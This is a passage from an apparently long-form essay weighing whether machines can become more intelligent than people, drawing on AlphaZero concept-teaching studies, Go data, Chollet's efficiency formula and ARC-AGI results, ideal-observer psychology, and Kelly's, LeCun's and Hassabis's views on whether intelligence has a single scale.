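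v·z(chosen line, move t) ≥ v·z(worse line, move t) for every move t.

They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. The chosen plan keeps the resulting quantity higher, or lower, than the alternatives do, so that quantity is a possible reason for choosing the plan.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using example positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To exclude the familiar ones, they then kept only those that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

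Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They tried to solve the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
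| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. One grandmaster called an idea from the same concept useful but "not natural".

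The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. The selection of concepts matters even more for Deutsch's claim, because the researchers discarded any concepts they couldn't teach to another program. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but it can't show that they can learn all of it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level, and could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which produce the stronger play, accuracy fell to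 between 50 and 65 per cent.

Go provides evidence from many more players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, by comparing each move with the program's choice. Scientific American reports that the quality of human play stayed fairly level for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and other professionals in 2017. Players also started trying new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better play.

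A further study by Shin and colleagues makes it less likely that something other than the new programs caused the better play after 2016. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of such research, reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also covers an analysis by Choi and colleagues, in which move quality levelled off within two years at about two percentage points above its old level. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

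Even so, people remain far behind the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. No human has passed 3,900, and a player with that rating would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Deutsch could attribute the gap to speed, since no person can examine as many positions as a computer. Some evidence supports this, as AlphaGo Zero's developers found that its network rated only about 3,055, below the best humans, when it chose moves without looking ahead. So most of its advantage over people came from adding search to what it had learned, although it had also learned which lines were worth searching.

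*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether people can retain a machine's discovery after the machine is gone. The 1,155 paid participants chose paths through networks of links that gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. A learning program found it within five minutes. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered it.

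The researchers arranged the participants in groups, each with five generations of eight players, and each generation could learn by watching the one before. In 15 of the groups, three of the first eight players were machines. People in all 15 groups learned the strategy, and in nine groups the last generation still used it. About 30 to 50 per cent of the people in each later generation could also describe it in writing, so many were doing more than copying. But the whole strategy fits into a sentence, so the experiment shows that people can miss something easy to understand. It gives little evidence about whether anything is too hard for them. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, which successfully predicts the shapes of proteins but has not yet given biologists new intuitions of their own.

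### Deutsch on today's AI

Deutsch has long held that AGI is possible but that existing AI is not a step towards it. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Clifford Siskin summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI" and that AGIs would be people. An AI, in his sense, carries out a task that someone has given it, whereas a person can decide that the task isn't worth doing.

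In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would change his mind. Altman was speaking at an event in Berlin, and Deutsch joined by live link from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had "figured out quantum gravity", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*. Physicists have sought such a theory for decades to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. The model could also tell the story of how it had done so, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on them. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

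The story behind a solution matters to Deutsch as much as the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story. A model that produced the right equations on request might still be a tool. Passing Altman's test would show that a machine had become a universal explainer like us, which Deutsch has always said is possible. It wouldn't show that the machine could understand more than we can. If GPT-8 explained quantum gravity well enough for physicists to follow, that would fit his view of human understanding.

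He still seems sceptical of current methods. On 30 July 2026 he took part in a discussion titled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm" (LLMs are the large language models behind today's chatbots) at the Oxford programme Technology, Computation and Superintelligence. The results of Schut and colleagues partly support his position, since the grandmasters did better on most of the concepts after studying them, as he would expect. But the results also make it harder to say that progress in AI is no progress towards AGI, because a program that he would probably class as mere AI had found chess ideas that people could apparently learn.

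### What would settle the question

Deutsch doesn't claim to have proved his view. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what it is. Successfully teaching people any number of ideas wouldn't prove his view either, because the next idea might be one that people can't learn. But a single result that we knew to be correct, and that no human could come to understand with any amount of help, would count heavily against it.

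Checking that a proof is correct is easier than understanding it, since computers can check proofs that no one has read. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a computer to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers where a² + b² = c², but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Mathematicians understand the question and how the program divided it into cases, but nobody can explain why the limit falls at 7,825. This doesn't refute Deutsch, because as far as anyone knows the computer produced no explanation either. There may be no explanation beyond the cases themselves.

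A counterexample would therefore need evidence that the machine had an idea and not just an answer. The AlphaZero study suggests a way to look for such evidence. If one program could teach a concept to another from a few examples, and the second could then use it on new problems, the concept would be more than a list of results. Researchers could then try to teach it to people, with years of practice and the best explanations the machines could produce. If gifted people kept failing to learn it while modest programs succeeded, it would be hard to argue that humans can understand whatever machines can.

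Board games may be the wrong place to try this. Davidmanheim (2025) suggests in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that the structure of chess may keep even superhuman play mostly understandable, and that other subjects might have no such limit. Deutsch could also explain any failure by saying the students needed more time, a better teacher or more memory. To make that explanation testable, he would have to say in advance how much help is enough, and which additions to a brain would still leave a human doing the understanding.

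## The view that human learning is already close to the best possible

Deutsch's claim is about what people can eventually understand, while François Chollet is more interested in how much experience a learner needs to get there. In the post that Towell criticises, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that it measures how efficiently a learner turns experience into the ability to handle new situations, and that this efficiency has a maximum. His comparison with making a ball rounder illustrates this limit. A lump of clay gets much rounder in the first minute of rolling, but nobody can make a billiard ball noticeably rounder.

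Chollet accepts that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He doesn't count these as intelligence, and he says people can get most of them too, through "externalized cognitive tools" such as notebooks, calculators and databases.

The view is that the ratio has a maximum and that people are near it. Even if the ratio has a maximum, people could be far below it.

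### Why the ratio has a maximum

Suppose one player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities. Nineteen answers can distinguish only 524,288 numbers, so a player needs 20 to be sure of finding the right one. Trying one number after another takes about 500,000 questions on average. A player who roughly halves the range each time might need 25, and even a superintelligence could save only five of those.

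In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) applies similar reasoning to learning in general. He measures efficiency across a range of tasks, taking into account prior knowledge, experience and how difficult it is to generalise. He separates intelligence from skill because a system can become very skilled through enormous amounts of practice alone. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Francois Chollet*, he accused enthusiasts for large language models of "confusing skill and intelligence".

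For a single task and a single course of training, the core of his formula is

efficiency = G / (P + E).

Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough. P is the share of the information in S that the learner has at the start. E is the amount of information about S that the learner receives from experience, in the same units. G, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the information in S that is missing from the shortest solution to the training examples. Chollet then gives more weight to valuable tasks and higher levels of skill, and averages over many tasks and courses of training.

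A learner that ends up with S must have got all the information in it from somewhere, so P + E is at least 1. It can be far more than 1, because a learner that misses something has to see it again. If G is 0.8 and the learner starts with 30 per cent of what it needs, the results are:

| Times the learner must see each new piece of information | P + E | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.3 | 0.01 |
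| 10 | 7.3 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Going from 100 times to two times raises the efficiency about fortyfold, but going from two to one less than doubles it. The last row shows the maximum for this task.

Nobody can calculate a person's score, because the formula relies on the length of the shortest program, which no general procedure can find. (Towell says the theoretical optimum is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction.) The formula also leaves out the time and energy a learner uses, although Chollet suggests that later versions could include them. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person but needed the same experience would therefore get the same score. Even if people were at the maximum, Bostrom's speed superintelligence would still be possible, though Chollet wouldn't call it more intelligent.

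### What the ARC puzzles show

Chollet published a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as colouring in every enclosed area, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple shapes, so a solver gains little from having read more. ARC Prize, the non-profit he co-founded, has since released two harder versions.

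| Version | What the solver must do | People | Best machines in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few examples | 98% for one person who tried all 100 private puzzles; about 64% on average on a public set | Near the maximum; 87.5% as early as December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Infer several rules that interact | About 60% on average | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Work out the rules and goal of a game by playing it | Every game is solvable by people; the median number of actions sets the standard | 81.2% with written notes only; 100% when the model keeps its earlier reasoning |

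ARC Prize's leaderboard lists people at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 because at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, though nobody scored 100 per cent. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the figure should be about 53 per cent. By that estimate, the best machines now score well above a typical person. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for last year's winner.

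In a 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet said that failing the first version showed a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations, but that people overestimated what solving it meant.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI count the puzzles a system solves, not how much experience it needs. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the third version as the first in the series to measure learning efficiency formally, which it does by counting actions. At launch, according to The Decoder, the score for each level was (human actions / machine actions)², so a machine that took 100 actions where a person took 10 scored 1 per cent. A machine got no bonus for using fewer actions than the person.

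For the person in that formula, ARC Prize originally used the second best of ten first-time players. It found that this made luck too important, because one bad early choice could spoil a player's score however well they played afterwards. It now uses the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, took part in the tests.

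In March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Astra wrote the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used it to plan its moves. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

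This is evidence against the claim that human learning is near the maximum. If one system can finish these games in about half as many actions as the median successful player, that player used at least twice as many as necessary. The best players were presumably closer to the minimum. Some of the actions were for carrying out a plan rather than learning the rules, so part of Astra's advantage may be in planning.

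Prior knowledge makes the comparison harder to interpret. Astra had trained on a vast amount of human writing, and Chollet's formula puts prior knowledge in the denominator, so Astra could use fewer actions than a person and still have a lower ratio. But people also start with a lot, including a brain that evolved to deal with objects and space, and years of practice with them, and nobody has measured how much prior knowledge either side has.

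Some researchers reduce this problem by training models on almost nothing but the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that small networks with no previous training could be competitive. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on only about 1,000 puzzles, and it scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December a model trained from scratch had reached 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. These models still do worse than the average person, though the gap is shrinking quickly. The best evidence for human efficiency therefore comes from the tests that give machines the least prior knowledge.

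### Children and language models

Language seems to be stronger evidence that humans learn efficiently. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

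But Llama 3 learned much more from those words than a child does, including chemistry, law and several programming languages. When the BabyLM organisers limited entrants to 100 million words in 2023, the winning model scored higher overall on their language tests than models trained on trillions. A machine can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as much language as a child hears. The winning model went through the text many times, however, and under Chollet's formula the repeats would count as extra experience wherever the model had missed something.

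Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of data through the eyes, roughly as much as a large language model gets from text. Visual data can't explain the whole difference, because children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently. Genes can't contain anything comparable to the model's training text either, because the human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes and 11 trillion words take up tens of terabytes.

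People probably learn language far more efficiently than language models do with the usual training methods. But this compares people with only one kind of machine, so it doesn't show how efficient learning could be.

### Where people match an ideal observer

Researchers can measure how close people are to the maximum only on tasks where they can calculate that maximum. Psychologists use the term "ideal observer" for an imaginary participant who makes the best possible use of the available evidence.

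Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. If the errors of sight have variance σ_s² and those of touch have variance σ_t², an ideal observer gives sight the weight

w_s = (1/σ_s²) / (1/σ_s² + 1/σ_t²)

and gives touch the rest. If the typical error of sight is half that of touch, for example, sight should get a weight of four fifths. Ernst and Banks made the visual display less and less reliable, and people shifted their reliance to touch almost exactly as the formula prescribes. They did this without any calculation they were aware of.

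Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) reviewed a large number of experiments on other perceptual tasks and found that people often fall short of the ideal. When one answer is correct more often than another, people don't favour it enough. They also tend to spend longer on each decision than would earn them the most reward over a session, and are often more or less confident than they should be.

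Deliberate judgement can be further from the ideal. Ward Edwards (1968) described an experiment with two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red chips and 300 blue, the other with the numbers reversed. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The probability that it is the mostly red bag is therefore 97 per cent, but most people say between 70 and 80. Edwards estimated that people needed between two and five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

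People do better with familiar subjects. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006) asked participants to predict things like how long a man of a certain age would live or how much money a film would make in total. The typical answers were close to ideal. Predictions about pharaohs' reigns were much worse, because people had the wrong idea of how long pharaohs usually ruled.

These results don't support a general claim that human learning is nearly perfect. People come close when they combine what they see and feel, which animals have done for hundreds of millions of years, but they can be off by a factor of two to five when they reason about poker chips.

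### What a notebook can't do

Towell accepts that human sample efficiency is close to the maximum, but objects to Chollet's claim about tools. He argues that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can relate only about seven at a time, so they would miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together.

Experiments support the existence of such a limit and suggest that it is lower than seven. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) showed people bar charts and asked them to interpret how several variables combined to affect a result. Participants did worse with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The charts stayed in view, so forgetting the data does not explain these results.

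But a pattern can involve 500 variables and still be easy to state. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. Someone who knows the positions of only 499 switches can't tell whether the lamp is on, yet anyone who thinks of the rule can check it by counting the switches one at a time. Towell's objection applies to patterns that have no short rule, or whose rule nobody would think of without seeing many of the variables together.

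Towell offers protein structure as an example. A protein is a chain of hundreds or thousands of small units that all affect how it folds. Even with supercomputers, biologists tried for decades to predict the folded shape from the order of the units until AlphaFold succeeded. Towell attributes AlphaFold's success to relating all the units at once, and says no human can follow how it reaches its predictions.

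AlphaFold did far better than any unaided person could, but it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories. By Chollet's definition, it has great skill, but we can infer little from that about whether a machine can learn more than a person from the same experience. AlphaFold is also a tool that people built, so in one sense it supports Chollet's view, even though it hasn't yet given biologists new intuitions.

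Towell also takes hunches as a sign of the limit. An experienced mechanic may know that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why. Towell's explanation is that the pattern is too complex to fit into conscious thought. If so, the mechanic has still learned the pattern, so the hunch is evidence of a limit on explaining what we know and only indirectly of a limit on learning.

The ARC-AGI-3 results give another reason to doubt that memory and intelligence are separate. In July, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records of play (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. GPT-6 Astra's best score similarly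 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Better memory thus made the same model a much more efficient learner by ARC Prize's measure. But people already remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so these results don't show how much they would gain from a larger memory.

### Tasks that evolution didn't prepare us for

Towell's other main objection is that human learning is close to the best possible only for the kinds of problems that evolution tested. Our ancestors had to keep track of a few companions, make tools in a few steps and find their way between landmarks, so we are efficient at problems of about that size and kind. He supports this with the no free lunch theorem, according to which no method is best for every possible problem. A commenter on the forum post *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replies that the theorem matters only if all possible data is equally likely,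 which doesn't seem true of our universe.

A good example in Chollet's own paper supports the objection without the theorem. People looking at a map of points can quickly draw a route through all of them that is close to the shortest. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks look almost the same, but only finding the shortest route resembles anything our ancestors needed to do.

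Chollet uses the example to argue that human intelligence is general only within a limited range, and that a useful measure should cover tasks that matter to people. That is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but it makes his claim much weaker as an answer to whether anything could be more intelligent than humans. Human learning could be close to the best possible within that range and far from it outside, and physics or biology may include many problems that lie outside.

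### How much a small gain could matter

Even if human learning is close to the best possible, a small improvement in efficiency could have large effects when combined with speed. If a scientist needs 100 experiments to solve a problem, and each takes a week to plan and a week to run, the work takes 200 weeks. A machine that plans almost instantly but learns no more from each experiment would take about 100 weeks, because it still has to wait for the results. If it also needed only half as many experiments, it would take about 50. The faster a mind thinks, the more of its time it spends waiting for results, and the more it gains from needing less experience. Many copies of the machine, working on different problems, would all have the same advantage.

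Chollet's point about tools partly answers this, since the scientist could use software to plan the experiments too. But then, as with Deutsch's claim, the equipment might be doing the important work.

Some people go further than Chollet and say that only the equipment can ever become "super". They argue that there is a fixed set of ways to deal with a problem, such as reinterpreting it or reorganising the available resources, and that a machine can only use them faster and on a larger scale. They compare such a machine to a dragster, which is still a wheeled vehicle, like a bicycle. These categories are too broad to imply much of a limit. For example, a beginner and a grandmaster both reinterpret chess positions, but the grandmaster does it far better.

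### Measuring the distance

Vision researchers measure how close people come to the best possible performance by dividing the number of observations an ideal observer would need to reach a certain accuracy by the number a person needs. They call this ratio efficiency. Horace Barlow (1978) asked people to detect differences in the density of random dots and found an efficiency of about 50 per cent. Edwards's estimate for the poker chips corresponds to an efficiency of between 20 and 50 per cent.

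Researchers could do the same for more complex learning by inventing small worlds whose rules they know and telling every participant in advance which kinds of rule are possible. Participants would then start with more nearly equal knowledge, and the researchers could calculate how quickly an ideal learner would identify the right rule. ARC-AGI-3 resembles such a test, but it compares machines with the median person instead of the best possible player. The next version, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, will test whether machines can invent new ideas, so it is unlikely to compare them with the best possible player either.

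The most informative experiment would vary the number of interacting variables in each world and let people use notebooks and computers. If Chollet is right about tools, human efficiency should stay high as that number rises from three to 30, but if Towell is right, it should fall sharply at around five, however good the notes are. A single average over all the worlds could hide such a fall, because a person might reach 90 per cent of the maximum in one world and 5 per cent in another.

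## The view that intelligence has no single scale

The other three views all make some claim about where people rank in intelligence. Kevin Kelly thinks no such ranking exists, because minds differ in too many ways to be placed on a single scale. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether anything could be more intelligent than people.

### Kelly's essay

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that the expectation of superhuman AI rests on five assumptions, and he answers each with a counterclaim.

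| Assumption Kelly rejects | His own claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to copy human thinking in other materials |
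| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence with the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Bacteria, cockroaches and people all descend from three billion years of successful reproduction, so he counts them as equally evolved. He thinks minds can't be ranked on a single scale either. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things. Kelly expects machines to think in ways that no animal does, just as aeroplanes fly with propellers and fixed wings. He says they will solve problems that we can't, but that we should call them different from us rather than smarter.

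He also thinks that being good at one thing makes a mind worse at others. A mind that does everything would be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs and excellent at none. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class are stronger, faster and more precise than people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Kelly's third claim bears on Deutsch's argument that minds are generally equal except in speed and memory. Kelly thinks speed and memory largely determine which kinds of thinking a mind can do at all.

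Kelly's essay claims both that the idea of superhuman AI is meaningless and that superhuman AI is very unlikely. He puts its probability above zero and admits that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence. The two claims don't fit together well, because a meaningless statement can't have a probability. However, his prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better" is meaningful, and it can be tested without a single scale by comparing a machine with people one task at a time. Its accuracy depends on whether the trade-offs he describes apply to machines.

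### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun agrees with Kelly that human minds are specialised. In December 2025 he said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck" at it because people can't remember enough lines of play to search through them. In an earlier talk, reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, he said that people seem general to themselves partly because they are unaware of the problems they can't conceive of.

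Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He called a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he said that human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also thought that playing chess was the wrong feat to judge people by, because they may play it imperfectly but they invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

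Hassabis and LeCun could both be right. A person who could work through AlphaZero's calculations by hand, given centuries, is general in Hassabis's sense. With an ordinary memory and two hours to play, the same person loses at chess to a program on a phone, which is the kind of limit LeCun has in mind.

General intelligence can also be defined more modestly. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a 2026 argument by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks that it requires neither perfection nor mastery of every task, since no individual person has these. They also argue that it doesn't have to resemble human thinking. By this definition, people clearly have general intelligence, and a machine with serious weaknesses might have it too.

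Two months after the exchange, LeCun and three colleagues developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that we call Magnus Carlsen good at chess only because we compare him with other people. Programs that play much better are not hard to write. They reply to Hassabis that because human memory, time and attention are finite, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems and don't notice the rest.

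The fraction is certainly tiny, but it would be tiny for any mind. Suppose ten switches control a lamp. A rule specifies whether the lamp is on for each of the 1,024 switch settings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Almost all of them have no pattern and can be learned only by seeing nearly every case. No machine could do better, and people have no reason to want one to try. Carlsen is a more useful example because chess has plenty of structure, people care about it, and programs still play it far better than he does.

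Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. That doesn't produce a single scale either, because a system may learn chemistry quickly and carpentry slowly. To combine those speeds into one score, someone would still have to decide how much each task counts, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to judge which tasks are useful.

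They share Kelly's belief in trade-offs, and say the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. But they allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. This concession is important because such a system could add a part without weakening the others, just as a hospital can hire a radiologist without making its surgeons worse. Kelly's trade-off applies when different skills compete for the same fixed resources, as they do in a brain, but the owner of a data centre can often add more computers.

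### Why brilliance and blunders go together

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel explain in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* why a machine might do superb work and then fail at something a child can do. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They call it "familiar" if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is roughly that of typical people, and "strange" if the pattern is different. Strangeness therefore depends on how much a mind resembles ours, not on how good it is.

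When two systems reach the same results by different methods, they tend to fail in different places. Image-recognition programs are a well-studied example. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet a program that labelled the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, whereas some critics had concluded that the programs had never learned what the objects were. People make comparable errors with optical illusions, which would seem absurd to an observer who didn't share them, and nobody takes these errors as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

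Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a single absurd mistake by a machine shows only that it has a blind spot. If all minds could be ranked on a single scale, the mistake would be good evidence that the machine was far below us. Similarly, they think a high IQ test score may indicate wider abilities in a person, because those abilities tend to go together in people, but one cannot assume they do in a machine.

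They also expect any single score to be arbitrary. To produce one, someone would have to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, and choose a formula for combining the results. One reasonable set of choices might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable set might give a very different score. Even the list of tasks is disputable. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, but it isn't obvious whether that ability belongs in the same total as verbal puzzles.

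### An exam that people find easy

Among simple questions, current AI does worst on those that involve vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that need no expertise. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Several models got questions like this wrong, although AI had recently reached gold-medal level in a programming contest and helped make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move.

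The questions come in 136 groups, each containing an original and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers then counted a group as solved only if a model answered all four questions correctly on each of four tries. Under that rule, the same five models solved an average of 86 per cent of the groups.

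A fall of this kind is partly arithmetic. A model that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get 16 in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is much higher because the errors are concentrated on particular questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and hardly ever failed on the other three. One would expect this from Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account, since the blind spots are narrow and machines of similar design share them.

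Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers across all 18 models. In most of these, the model misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of one Google model, its score for consistency fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics and rule-following but by only three in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

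People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on the mathematical and logical ones, while the models did best at mathematics and worst at vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The human figures come from a larger set of draft questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

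The exam is much weaker evidence that people are more reliable than machines. Individual people, working without calculators, answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on the whole exam. The selection of questions had even favoured people, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed on it and at least three of four people had solved it. They didn't test whether people could get 16 answers in a row right.

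The profile is also becoming less uneven. By the standard of 16 correct answers, the weakest model solved 47 per cent of the mathematical groups and 4 per cent of the visual ones, while the strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 98 and 90 per cent. These figures suggest that a weakness in one generation of models needn't persist in later ones, though they don't describe everyday use, because Oran Kelly and colleagues chose questions that expose weaknesses.

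### Better at everything that matters

*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, answers "No". It adds that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and us. On this view, "more intelligent" can have a clear meaning even if no number measures intelligence.

An invented example shows when it does. Each of these three minds has a score out of ten on four abilities.

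| Mind | Memory | Logic | Planning | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

One mind beats another outright if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. Its total score across abilities will then be higher whatever positive weights we choose, so nobody has to decide how much memory matters compared with vision.

Neither B nor C beats the other outright. If all four abilities count equally, C has the higher average, 7.5 to 6. If vision counts for 70 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each, B wins by 6.6 to 5.4. This is the situation that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, in which the ranking depends on a choice that nobody can show to be correct. (The Legg-Hutter score makes one such choice by giving simpler tasks more weight.)

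C doesn't beat A on every ability either, since A has slightly better vision. But if the other three abilities share the remaining weight equally, A ranks higher only when vision makes up more than six sevenths of the total weight. So the lack of a single correct scale doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. Some rankings change with a small shift in the weights, but others stay the same under almost any sensible weighting.

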